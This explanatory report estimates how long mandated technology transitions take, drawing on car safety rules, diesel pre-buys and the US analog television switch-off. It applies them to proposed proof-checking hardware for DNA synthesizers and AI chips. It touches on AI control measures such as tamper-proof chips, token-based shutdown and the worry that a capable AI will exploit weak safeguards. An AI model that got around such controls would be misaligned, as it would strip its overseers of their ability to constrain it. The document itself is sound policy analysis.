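# How long mandated technology transitions have taken in practice

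## What a mandated transition involves and why proof-checking hardware would need one

A mandated transition begins when a government, or another body that can penalize noncompliance, orders people to replace, repair or switch off a technology. Governments have ended analog television and made truck owners fit exhaust filters. Payment card networks pushed American shops into buying terminals that read chips. The order usually names a date, but that date doesn't establish how long the work will take. Suppose a law required a new safety component in every DNA synthesizer, the laboratory machine that builds DNA from a typed sequence. How many years would pass before nearly all the synthesizers in use had one?

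Some AI safety researchers want dangerous machines to contain proof-checking hardware, a device that carries out an action only after checking a mathematical proof that the action meets a stated rule. Even if the device works perfectly, it protects very little until most of the machines that can do harm contain it. Few owners would pay extra for a machine that will not do some jobs, so adoption that wide would probably take a mandate.

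### The proposal

The proposal comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research. They start from the worry that a very capable AI system, or a person using one, will find whatever weakness a safeguard has. Testing can find faults but cannot show that there are none. A proof can, at least for the property it covers, because no system, however capable, can prove a false statement.

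In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people write a specification, a formal statement of what a machine may do. An AI system, which nobody needs to trust, then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. They call this combination proof-carrying code, a term from George Necula's work in the 1990s. Secure hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, would not run a program that lacked a valid proof. A DNA synthesizer would not print, and a drone would not fly, without a proof of safety.

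Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it by drone. They would put a check at every stage, from the design software to the drone. Coverage matters because the check on synthesizers stops the group only if it cannot use an older synthesizer without a checker.

The hardware also has to resist tampering by its owner. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and then erase the device's cryptographic keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related design for AI chips, called flexHEG, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the chip, its memory and a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, defines a wider family of such approaches.

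Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories. They want a global industry standard and a law requiring every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only code with a proof of compliance. They compare this to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy government experts before it may sell a drug. In a December talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) argued that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

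Tegmark and Omohundro set no date for the first laboratory to comply or the last old GPU to be retired, and they say little about machines already in use. They come closest to a timetable when they answer the objection that automating the writing and verification of programs will take decades. They reply that most AI researchers had until recently thought GPT-4's abilities were decades away, but this addresses only software. In a follow-up, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) concede that replacing insecure hardware will be "a much larger project". Their hopeful scenario starts in 2025 with an AI model that generates verified software and hardware, and it ends with GPUs that execute only constrained models. They give no dates for the steps in between.

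### Why checking is the easy part

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid proof can mean searching through an enormous number of them. Checking a finished proof only means confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker of 300 lines of code. A recent, very large proof gives a better idea of how much computing the checking takes. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Volunteers certified it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026), in *Verification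 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker finished in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another in about 28 minutes on 80.

A server can do this easily, but the faster check needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than a small drone can spare. Proofs about drones may be much shorter. Tegmark and Omohundro also allow for checking in advance and for devices that verify a cryptographic signature, so a drone might only need to confirm that a trusted server had already accepted the proof. A device could also keep a record of the programs it has checked to avoid checking them again.

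Proof checkers also need maintenance. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's core and in other proof checkers that year, after AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner's remedy was a checker that is itself proved correct. Sutherland found that the versions of two checkers included with a recent Lean release could not process the Riemann proof because it used a kind of definition they did not support. A newer build of one of them accepted it. Devices in the field would need updates to fix bugs and to support more kinds of definitions, and each update would need protection against tampering.

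Finding proofs, meanwhile, has become much easier. In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk with the same title as the 2023 one, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could produce verified code with 82% success in Dafny, a language built for the purpose, and 27% in Lean. The Riemann proof came a year later. Such progress may well speed up chip design, but it does not remove old synthesizers from laboratories.

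### The four phases

A transition has four phases, and they overlap:

- setting the standard
- producing compliant units
- installing them
- dealing with the remainder

Setting the standard means writing down what a compliant unit must do and how an inspector can check that it does. For proof-checking hardware, the hard part is writing the safety rule. In the discussion under the post by Goldhaber and Omohundro, a commenter who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how a specification for a biology laboratory could block unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with rules that are easy to state, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. That seems sensible, but it means that biology laboratories, which they want to protect first, may be among the last to get a full standard.

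Even a modest standard takes time. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some means of revealing illegal diversion. The May 2025 text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement, while the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year. Rehman (2026) points out this change in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and assumes that industry pressure explains it. In November 2026, negotiators were still working on the act as part of the annual defense bill.

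A June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would require the Secretary to report to Congress by day 210, propose regulations by day 270 and issue a final rule within a year. The Secretary could act before these deadlines. The requirement is also far weaker than proof checking. Audits of where the chips are could satisfy it, and it does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A processor that will not run unproven code would seem to be such a mechanism. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

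To produce compliant units, manufacturers can build the component into new machines or make parts to retrofit machines already in use. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), retrofitting AI chips could shorten the time to deployment and reduce reliance on chip designers. One option it describes is to replace the part that connects a chip to its network with one that also does the checking. However, an attacker might find it easier to separate an added part from the chip, and the supply chain for the parts may need its own security.

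The third phase, installation, changes the installed base, which is all the units of a technology in use at a given time. Where owners wait for old machines to wear out, the pace depends on service life, which is how long a unit stays in use. Simple replacement formulas convert service life into a minimum duration. Meanwhile, the old and new technologies run side by side, and this dual operation can be expensive because somebody has to maintain both.

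Most of the old equipment still in use at the deadline belongs to holdouts, the owners and organizations that have not complied. A holdout may object to the rule, lack the money or spare part needed to comply, or not know the rule exists. Authorities can fine holdouts, exempt them or give them more time. If authorities instead shut down the old system, they create stranded devices, working machines that can no longer function without it.

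### Three measures of completion

"Nearly all of them have it" can refer to the new technology's share of units sold (sales share), units in place (stock share), or use, such as transactions or traffic (use share).

In an invented country with 1,000 DNA synthesizers, a law has for some years required a proof checker in every new one. All the synthesizers that laboratories buy this year have the checker, so the sales share is 100%. Of the 1,000 machines in place, 600 have it, so the stock share is 60%. Each of these newer machines prints 34 batches of DNA a month, while each older one prints 9. The machines with checkers therefore produce 20,400 of the 24,000 monthly batches, which is a use share of 85%.

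These figures are all accurate, but which one matters depends on how the harm occurs. When harm accumulates with ordinary use, as it does with exhaust fumes, use share is a fair guide to how much of the problem remains. Proof-checking hardware is meant to stop adversaries, who can seek out an unprotected machine, so the relevant figure is the number of synthesizers without a checker. That number is still 400, and it would be ten even at a stock share of 99%.

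GPUs differ somewhat from synthesizers because training a leading AI model takes a great many of them working together, so a few stray chips would matter less than a few stray synthesizers. A large stock of old chips in one place could still matter a great deal, and a rule that covers only new sales or exports would not apply to it.

### The levers

Authorities have four main levers for moving these numbers:

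- A liability shift moves the cost of losses to the party that has not upgraded.
- A subsidy pays some or all of the owner's cost of upgrading.
- A hard cutoff sets a date after which the old technology stops working or its owner may no longer use it.
- A procurement rule requires a buyer, usually a government, to purchase only compliant products.

A procurement rule affects new sales and can give manufacturers a first market, but it does not affect machines whose owners are not buying. Subsidies and liability shifts give those owners a reason to act early. Of the four levers, only a hard cutoff forces them to act, and it requires either inspectors or a technical means of switching off the old units.

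Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that AI chips such as GPUs could require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep operating. Whoever issues the tokens could then shut the chips down by stopping the supply. This would work only on chips built with the token requirement. Older chips would keep running, so the first cutoff, which retires today's hardware, would still depend on finding the machines.

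### Kinds of evidence

Records of past transitions are very uneven. Replacement models calculate how fast existing stock can be replaced. Household surveys tracked who was ready for the end of analog television, while organizations reported their own progress on year 2000 computer repairs. Incident reports describe what failed when mobile networks closed. Fraud data, roadside exhaust readings and internet traffic counts come closer to measuring actual use or its effects. Auditors have compared smart meter programs with their original plans. For post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, the evidence is still mostly plans and forecasts.

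## Models of equipment replacement and the floor set by service life

If a law covers only new DNA synthesizers, the old ones stay in use until they break or their owners retire them, so service life sets a minimum length for the transition. A few short formulas give a rough estimate of that minimum. It depends on how long machines last on average, and also heavily on how much their lifespans vary.

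### Fixed lives and random retirement

Take 1,000 synthesizers, none with a checker, on the day the law takes effect. Suppose that each lasts exactly 15 years, that their ages run evenly from new to 15, and that laboratories replace each one when it dies. If L is the service life, the share of old machines after t years is

1 − t/L

With L = 15, the old share falls to 10% after 13.5 years, and the last old machine goes in year 15.

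Now suppose that machines fail at random. Each has the same chance of failing this year whether it is one year old or thirty, and the mean life is still 15 years. The old share becomes

exp(−t/15)

and takes about 34.5 years to fall to 10%.

| Share of machines converted | Years, if every machine lasts 15 years | Years, if machines fail at random with a mean life of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 10.4 |
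| 90% | 13.5 | 34.5 |
| 99% | 14.9 | 69.1 |

Under either assumption, about 67 machines retire in the first year. With fixed lives, another 67 retire every year after that. With random failure, one-fifteenth of the old machines still in use retire each year, so once only 100 remain, about seven retire in a year. When the law takes effect, a machine with a fixed life has an average of 7.5 years left, while one that fails at random has an average of 15, regardless of its age.

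Real equipment usually falls between the random and fixed-life models. Old machines wear out faster than new ones, which the random model leaves out. But some owners keep a machine running for years after everyone else has scrapped theirs, and the fixed-life model doesn't account for them.

### Growth in the stock

Both formulas assume that the number of machines stays the same. If the total stock instead multiplies by G each year, and S(t) is the fraction of the original machines still in use after t years, the old share is

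S(t)/G^t

If synthesizers fail at random and their number grows 10% a year (G = 1.1), the old share falls to 10% after about 14 years instead of 34.5. By then the country has nearly 3,900 synthesizers, and 388 of the original 1,000 still work.

Growth in an industry reduces the share of its machines that are old, but not the number of old machines. Someone looking for a synthesizer without a checker would find as many as if the industry had not grown. Growth helps more where the danger depends on the share, as it may with AI chips, whose numbers have risen very quickly.

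Growth also lowers the average age of a stock. Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026) compares that figure with nearly 13 years in the United States. A country that bought most of its cars recently will have young cars whether or not its owners scrap them sooner, so average age alone is a poor guide to service life.

### Car safety features as a test

Cars are a good test of these models because states register them and federal safety rules have often applied only to new ones. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counted 289 million light vehicles in the United States and just over 16 million new registrations in 2024. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts about the same number of sales for 2026, 16.1 million. Dividing the number of vehicles by yearly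 new registrations gives a mean life of about 18 years.

If every car lasted exactly 18 years, the average car on the road would be about 9 years old, but if cars failed at random and lasted 18 years on average, it would be about 18. *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* (Kirchner, 2026) quotes a Toyota executive as saying that the average has just reached a record 13 years, which is roughly midway between the two models' predictions.

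*New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012), a Cars.com article, uses the same division with older numbers, dividing 240 million vehicles by 10 million new ones a year to get at least 24 years. The 10 million is probably too low. Registrations of 2008 models, for instance, rose from 10.8 million in 2008 to 13.6 million in 2010 because dealers keep selling a model year after the calendar year ends.

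Those registration counts come from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-supported research group that has forecast the spread of safety features since 2012. For the most detailed forecast available, *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), the institute recorded whether each car model had a feature as standard, as an option or not at all, and matched this to registrations from 1976 to 2023. It used data from 13 manufacturers to help estimate how many buyers had chosen the optional features. To project the fleet forward, it assumed that new registrations would grow by 0.7% a year and that cars of each age would leave the road at about the same rate as over the past 30 years, but slightly more slowly with each new model year.

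Two of the features are mandatory. Federal rules have required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, on light vehicles since September 2011. In 2023 it was standard or optional on 80% of registered vehicles, and the institute predicts 95% in 2034. Rear cameras became mandatory in May 2018. An estimated 57% of registered vehicles had one in 2023, and the institute predicts 95% in 2040. According to an update the following year, which the National Safety Council cites, about 78% of vehicles are expected to have cameras by 2029.

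A rule on new cars takes 22 or 23 years to bring a feature to 95% of the fleet. With a mean vehicle life of 18 years, the fixed-life model would give 17 years and the random model 54. Cars are much closer to the fixed-life figure, although the transition was shorter for these features because carmakers had been fitting them before the rules took effect. Stability control was already available on 27% of registered vehicles in 2010.

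The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012) gives the best estimate for a feature starting from almost nothing. Forward collision warning was then available on about 1% of registered vehicles. If every new car had carried it from model year 2013, it would have reached 95% in 2034, 21 years later. That estimate now looks optimistic, because the same study predicted that stability control would reach 95% in 2029, five years earlier than the current forecast.

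Americans have been keeping their cars longer, which probably explains part of the slip. The average age rose from 10.4 years in 2008 to 12.1 in 2021, according to the Korean newspaper report *새차 너무 비싸* (헤럴드경제, 2026), which cites expensive new cars, costly loans and better durability as reasons. New registrations also fell 22% in 2020, during the pandemic.

In the 2012 study, requiring collision warning on all new cars brought the 95% date forward by about 15 years, from around 2049. By the time of a later bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute (2015), carmakers were adopting such features faster on their own, and a mandate would have saved at most six years. Proof checkers look more like the earlier case, since few manufacturers would add one without being required to. A mandate could greatly speed up their adoption, but it could still take two decades.

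Nearly all of these dates are forecasts. The figure for driver's front airbags is an exception. Federal law began to require them on some vehicles in 1996, and they were standard on virtually every model by 2001, but about 13% of registered vehicles still had none in 2010.

The forecasts are also least reliable for the last few percent of vehicles, which would matter most for proof-checking hardware. The institute fits a curve that by construction approaches 100% slowly, so its forecasts for the last 5%, about 14 million vehicles in the American fleet, depend mostly on the choice of curve. No feature had reached 100% when the institute wrote, and it warns that none may, because collectors keep old cars.

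The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its guide to securing industrial control systems, estimates that the components that run factories and power plants last roughly 10 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 for ordinary office computers. If a rule covered only new controllers and each lasted exactly 10 years, it would take nine years for 90% of the controllers in use to comply.

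### What shortens the wait and what lengthens it

Service life sets a minimum transition time only when rules exempt existing machines. Retrofitting avoids that limit. California's truck rule, for example, pushed owners to add exhaust filters to trucks already on the road. The pace then depends on the supply of parts and of people to fit them. If technicians can convert 20 synthesizers a month, converting 1,000 takes a little over four years, however long a synthesizer lasts.

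Software updates can be faster still. In 2024, the trade publication CollisionWeek reported a Highway Loss Data Institute finding that a software upgrade had lowered the theft rate of Hyundai and Kia cars sold without electronic immobilizers, which stop a thief from starting the engine. Owners did not have to replace their cars. But an update can add a function only if the machine has the hardware to run it. An old synthesizer might accept new code that checks proofs, but if its owner can reinstall the old code, the check will not stop an adversary.

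Early scrappage means paying owners to retire machines that still work. In the fixed-life example, a third of the original synthesizers remain after 10 years. To complete the transition then instead of in year 15, a government would have to buy out all 333, each with up to five years of use left. In *The US Vehicle Fleet Turns Over One Vehicle at a Time*, Barnard (2026) describes the sort of owner such a scheme has to persuade, a reader who plans to repair his inherited 1995 Dodge Ram until it rusts away, someone makes him stop driving it or he can no longer afford the gasoline. Barnard thinks this is sensible when a new electric pickup costs $50,000, and proposes a combined scrappage payment and purchase incentive of $10,000 to $15,000 for such cases.

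Remote disabling is the quickest method where the machines allow it, but they become unusable, and any useful work they were doing stops the same day.

Resale, by contrast, lengthens the transition. A smaller laboratory may buy another's worn-out synthesizer as its first. If a second owner gets five more years out of each machine, L rises from 15 to 20 years and 90% conversion takes 18 years instead of 13.5. Scrappage schemes therefore need to destroy the old machines. Otherwise, they may just pay to move them to new owners, possibly ones the authorities know less about.

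### Buying ahead of the rule

Owners can also stock up on the old technology before a rule begins. If laboratories buy the 67 machines they would have bought in the law's first year just before it takes effect, no compliant machines enter service during that year, and 90% conversion takes 14.5 years instead of 13.5. The machines bought early are new when the law takes effect, so they are among the last to be retired.

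New federal emission standards for heavy diesel engines took effect with the 2007 model year and made trucks more expensive. American buyers seem to have bought trucks early to avoid them. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017) modeled how buyers who expect such a rule would time their purchases and retirements, then compared the predictions with truck sales. They found that sales spiked in the months before the standards and slumped by about the same amount afterward. They expect a similar pattern wherever a rule causes a sudden change and people can choose when to act.

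A similar pattern appeared around an earlier diesel deadline. Lam and Bausell (2007) examined heavy-truck production in the United States and Canada from 1992 to 2003 and found that it rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before manufacturers had to comply. They caution that truck operators may have been avoiding the new engines or reacting to other uncertainties.

A paper from NADA, the car and truck dealers' association, cites a survey by the consultancy NERA that estimated buyers purchased 104,077 extra trucks before the 2007 standards. The figure deserves some suspicion because dealers had an interest in showing that the rule disrupted their market.

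ERM (2022), another consultancy, disputes that the rule was responsible. It compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, month by month, around the engine rules of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. It found no effect on manufacturing employment and attributed the 2007 sales pattern to other factors. The employment result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a factory can keep its workforce through a few months of unusual orders. Still, the size of the effect depends entirely on how many trucks fleets would have bought in 2006 without the rule, which nobody can observe. But the timing of the spike and the slump makes it hard to deny that fleets bought some trucks early.

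The deadline did not end sales of the old engines either. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported an estimate that about 40,000 pre-2007 engines and more than 59,000 unsold trucks were still in the supply chain at the end of 2006, so buyers could still get a truck with an old engine early in 2007. *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that at the start of 2026 some fleets were again considering a small advance purchase, this time before the 2027 emission rules, even though the exact requirements were not yet known.

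### How owners respond

A replacement model takes the retirement rate as an input, usually from years when no rule was in force, but the rule can change that rate. If it makes new machines more expensive, owners have a reason to keep old ones longer, and the model cannot show how much longer unless someone has already measured the delay in a similar case. The truck studies come closest to such a measurement, but they covered the response to a more expensive engine that could still pull any load the old one could.

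A rear camera is an even milder case, since it does not stop the driver from doing anything. A proof checker would block some jobs, and a laboratory that wanted those jobs done would have a strong reason to buy an old synthesizer and maintain it. The laboratories that upgraded on schedule would mostly be the ones that never wanted to print anything dangerous. The formulas omit this difference between laboratories because they treat all 1,000 machines as interchangeable. For a rule that covers only new machines, the two decades or so that cars take is probably closer to a best case than to a typical one.

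## Household surveys and the switch-off of analog television

A rule that covers only new cars leaves old cars on the road. When the United States moved to digital television, the government also ordered stations to stop the analog broadcasts that old sets needed. An analog set with only an antenna could then no longer receive programs unless its owner added a converter box or subscribed to cable or satellite. Today's DNA synthesizers do not depend on a signal that an authority could stop in this way.

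### Three deadlines

The government wanted the radio spectrum that analog television occupied, and digital broadcasts need less of it. *Digital Television Transition* (2007), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, put the gain at 108 megahertz, some for emergency services and the rest for auction.

A 1997 law required stations to end analog broadcasts by December 31, 2006. However, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had to extend the deadline in any local market where 15% or more of households could not yet receive digital television. Households that were slow to buy digital equipment could therefore delay the switch-off in their market.

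Congress later replaced this test with a fixed date. The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which became law in February 2006, required all full-power stations to end analog broadcasts after February 17, 2009. A separate rule required every television made, imported or shipped across state lines from March 1, 2007 to have a digital tuner, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* (2009). Shops could still sell leftover analog sets if they displayed a warning.

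In January 2009, the federal program that helped households buy converter boxes ran out of money, and Barack Obama's transition team asked Congress to delay the switch-off. The Senate agreed unanimously. The House first tried a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and the bill failed, 258 to 168. The House passed a slightly revised version on February 4, and Obama signed it on February 11, six days before the deadline. The DTV Delay Act moved the deadline to June 12, 2009, but let stations switch earlier if the FCC had no objection.

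About 790 full-power stations switched early, and the other 971 ended their regular analog programs on June 12, 2009. The transition took 12 years from the 1997 law, but only three years and four months from the law that set a firm date.

### How the coupon program ran out of money

Nobody knew how many households would need a converter box, because the United States does not license televisions. In 2005, an electronics trade group estimated 11 million and GAO suggested 21 million, according to *Outside the Box* (2010) by NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the converter box program. NTIA had no way to check which homes relied on an antenna, so it let every household apply.

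From January 1, 2008, a household could request one or two coupons online or by phone, fax or mail. NTIA checked the address against a postal database and sent the coupons as plastic cards, each worth $40 toward one converter box. Boxes cost $40 to $70. The shop ran the card through its payment system, and the government reimbursed the shop. Unused cards expired after 90 days, and the $40 went back into the fund.

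The address check excluded some people who were likely to need a converter box. Nursing home residents could not apply because they did not have postal addresses of their own, and neither could most people who received mail at a post office box. NTIA relaxed both rules in October 2008, four months before the original deadline.

By law, NTIA could commit no more than $1.34 billion to coupons, and every coupon it issued counted toward that limit, whether or not anyone used it. The program reached the limit on January 4, 2009, and NTIA announced this the next day. New applicants joined a waiting list and received coupons only as other people's expired. TV Tech's *NTIA statistics reveal status of DTV converter coupon program* reports that, as of January 15, shoppers had redeemed 19.8 million coupons, 13.7 million had expired and 11 million were still active. The government had paid out only about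 $757 million. Over $400 million was committed to the active coupons, many of which nobody would ever use.

In *Testimony of Acting Assistant Secretary Gomez on the Digital Television Transition*, Gomez (2009) told a House subcommittee that the waiting list peaked at 4.2 million coupons on March 5. By then, the economic stimulus law had given the program another $650 million, with at least $490 million for 12.25 million more coupons, up to $90 million for public education and technical help, and $70 million for distribution and administration. NTIA cleared the list on March 21.

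When the program closed in November, people had redeemed about 35 million of the 64.1 million coupons mailed, and about $455 million was left over, according to TV Tech's *DTV Converter Box Coupon Program Officially Ends*. The redeemed coupons were worth about $1.4 billion. The original ceiling would have been only slightly too low if NTIA could have counted coupons against it when people redeemed them.

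GAO's *Digital Television Transition* (September 2008) warned that coupon requests would probably spike as the deadline approached and that NTIA had no specific plan for this. NTIA issued its *Final Phase Plan for Distributing TV Converter Box Coupons* (2008) two months later, when it was processing about 3.2 million coupons a month. By mid-January 2009, orders over the previous 30 days had averaged about 260,000 a day, more than twice the average since the program began. GAO was right about the spike and the wait for coupons, but its recommendation addressed processing speed, and the budget ran out first.

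By March 2009, nearly 32,000 retail outlets accepted the coupons, although GAO had questioned in 2007 whether enough retailers would take part. GAO had also criticized the FCC for having no comprehensive plan. The FCC's chairman replied that its various orders amounted to such a plan.

### What the surveys measured

Most of the readiness figures came from Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences. It called a home "completely unready" if none of its televisions could receive digital broadcasts. *The Digital Television Switch* (Erichson, 2009) explains that Nielsen took these figures from its metered panels, samples of homes whose viewing it already recorded. Nielsen therefore did not have to rely on people knowing what kind of tuner they had.

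In January 2008, 10.5% of homes were completely unready for the analog switch-off. Later figures come from Nielsen's *800,000 Homes Have Upgraded to DTV Since June 12 Transition* (2009), Gomez's testimony and TV Tech's *Border and LP Stations Take Up DTV Disruption Slack* (2009).

| Date in 2009 | Share of homes completely unready | Approximate number of homes |
|---|---|---|
| January 18 | 5.7% | 6.5 million |
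| February 15 | 4.4% | 5.0 million |
| June 7 | 2.5% | 2.8 million |
| June 14 | 2.2% | 2.5 million |
| June 28 | 1.5% | 1.7 million |
| July 12 | 1.3% | 1.5 million |

The February number is the percentage multiplied by about 114 million television homes.

Broader definitions gave much larger numbers. TV Tech's *Nine million U.S. households completely unready for DTV transition* reported that in October 2008 Nielsen counted over 9 million completely unready homes and another 12.6 million with at least one set that would stop working, together nearly one in five homes. A GAO survey that spring found that up to 35% of households had at least one television without a subscription service. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), which wanted to show that viewers were prepared, released a SmithGeiger survey that found 2.2 million unprepared households on June 3, 2009. Nielsen found somewhat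 more four days later.

On June 7, 5.1% of African American homes and 4.3% of Hispanic homes were completely unready, compared with 1.9% of white homes. The figure was 4.6% for people under 35 and 1.3% for people over 55. Officials had worried about older viewers, and had reason to, since a 2007 survey found that households with someone 65 or older were more likely to use an antenna (24% against 19%). NTIA gave $2.7 million to a national association of agencies on aging to help older viewers prepare. That help may have worked, or younger people may have cared less about broadcast television. In either case, antenna use in the 2007 survey was a poor predictor of which households would be unready.

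Stated plans to request coupons were also a poor guide to how many would be used. In GAO's survey, all respondents in antenna-only homes who planned to buy a converter box said they were likely to request a coupon. By March 2009, antenna-only homes had redeemed 59% of the coupons they had received.

A home could also count as ready and still lose channels, because a weak digital signal gives no picture where a weak analog one would give a fuzzy picture. This problem had already appeared in Wilmington, North Carolina, where most stations went digital on September 8, 2008, as a trial. In the first five days, the FCC received 1,828 calls, equal to about 1% of the area's television households. Only 5% of the callers had not known about the switch. Nearly 23% had trouble with antennas or reception, and 30% lived outside the Wilmington market and had lost its NBC station, whose digital signal did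 not reach as far as its analog one had.

From June 8 to June 15, around the national shutoff, the FCC's help line received over 900,000 calls, equal to roughly 0.8% of television homes. On June 14, 49% of the calls were about reception and 28% were about setting up converter boxes. The Wilmington trial had been a good guide to both the number of calls and the main complaint. Neither could have been predicted from Nielsen's readiness figures, which covered only equipment.

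On June 28, 60% of the "completely unready" homes could still watch something, usually a low-power station, a station from across the border or a relay of an American station.

### Whether the delay helped

On the day of the shutoff, NTIA said that the delay and extra money had cut the number of unready households from 6.5 million to 2.8 million. The 6.5 million figure was from January, and by two days before the original deadline the number had already fallen to about 5 million, which the four extra months then roughly halved.

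The share of unready households fell by about 0.33 percentage points a week in the four weeks before February 15. The decline slowed to 0.12 points a week over the next 16 weeks, then returned to 0.33 points a week in the three weeks from June 7, which included the shutoff.

Clearing the waiting list did not noticeably speed up households' preparations either. The list had held requests from over 2 million households, nearly 2% of all television homes, but the share of homes that were unready fell by only half a percentage point in the six weeks after March 15. Many households on the list probably had another set that worked, or did not get around to connecting a box.

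By February 17, 637 stations, about a third of the total, had gone digital, 417 of them on that day. The FCC called the early results "encouraging", but they are limited evidence of what would have happened without the delay. Most of these stations were in smaller markets, and where every major network's station wanted to switch, the FCC made at least one keep broadcasting local news and emergency information in analog. Viewers in New York or Los Angeles might have had a much harder time if all their stations had gone digital that day. The early switches probably helped by spreading requests for assistance over several months.

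The delay probably spared about 2.5 million homes a loss of service, though for many of them the loss would have been partial or brief. It also made stations that had not switched pay for four more months of dual operation. The outgoing Commerce Secretary, Carlos Gutierrez, had proposed keeping the February date and letting NTIA commit another $250 million so it could send coupons immediately. That would have dealt with the waiting list, but the slow progress after March 21 suggests that the plan would not have reached most unready homes in time.

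Nielsen expected most of the homes that were still unready to act once the signal ended, according to a release that ecoustics (2009) reprinted. It was largely right, as the number of unready homes fell from 2.8 million to 1.5 million in the five weeks after June 7. The readiness figures gave a good estimate of how many homes would lose service on a given day, but not of how long they would go without it.

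### The stations that kept analog

The 2009 deadline did not apply to low-power stations, which serve small areas, or to translators, which relay other stations' programs to remote places. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service thought they might have to switch in 2012. It took much longer, according to the FCC's *State of Alaska Request for Waiver of Section 74.731(m)* (2021). Class A stations, a group of low-power stations with extra protection from interference, finished on September 1, 2015. The others had the same deadline, but the FCC moved it to July 13, 2021, because a coming spectrum auction was likely to disrupt their plans.

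Shortly before that date, over 1,000 analog stations had not converted or even applied for a digital construction permit, according to NAB's *Analog TV Translators and LPTV Stations Must Go Dark on July 13* (2021). The FCC kept the deadline anyway, except for 15 translators in rural Alaska, which could broadcast in analog until January 10, 2022.

Alaska began converting its translators in 2013 and expected to finish by 2017, but many sites had no road, and crews could build for only about 12 weeks a year. One of the 15 translators served an Aleutian village of 61 people. If the FCC had enforced the rule, the communities served by these translators would have lost their only television service. Low-power analog broadcasting lasted 12 years longer than full-power analog, and slightly longer still in Alaska.

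### Berlin, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Berlin moved much faster. Its broadcasters and media regulator agreed on a plan in February 2002, and the last analog transmitters went off in August 2003, a year and a half later. Most homes there already had cable or satellite, so relatively few needed a new box. The Netherlands, where cable was also very common, ended analog broadcasts nationwide on a single night in December 2006.

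Antennas were far more important in the United Kingdom. In September 2005, the government announced a timetable for switching one region at a time. The town of Whitehaven went first in late 2007, and Northern Ireland went last in October 2012, seven years after the announcement. Working by region let the organizers correct mistakes before switching the larger cities, but it took longer than the American switch, measured from when each government set firm dates. Measured from 1999, when British ministers first set out their plan to end analog, the transition took 13 years, about as long as the American one took from the 1997 law.

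### No end date for the current digital standard

American broadcasters want to replace ATSC 1.0, the digital standard of the 2009 transition, with ATSC 3.0, which is internet-based. Older digital televisions need new equipment to receive ATSC 3.0. As of early December 2026, the FCC has not set a date for ending ATSC 1.0.

Under rules from 2017, a full-power or Class A station that moves to ATSC 3.0 must keep its main channel available in the old standard, ATSC 1.0, according to CommLawCenter's *A Simulcast Sunset on the Horizon as FCC Adopts NextGen TV NPRM*. In February 2025, NAB asked the FCC to end ATSC 1.0 in the 55 largest markets in 2028 and everywhere else in 2030. The FCC's draft that October did not include a mandatory deadline, according to *FCC Tees Up Next Gen TV Transition for October Open Meeting* (2025). The FCC's published proposal, *Authorizing Permissive Use of the "Next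 Generation" Broadcast Television Standard* (2025), would instead let stations choose whether to broadcast in both standards.

The FCC has not yet made a final decision, and Butts (2026), in *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown*, considers it highly unlikely that NAB's dates will hold. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said on December 2, 2026, that the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0 (Tayloe and Daneman, 2026, *Carr: FCC Isn't 'All In' on ATSC 3.0*). The FCC's other options include a rival standard called 5G broadcast, an auction of the broadcasters' spectrum and doing nothing.

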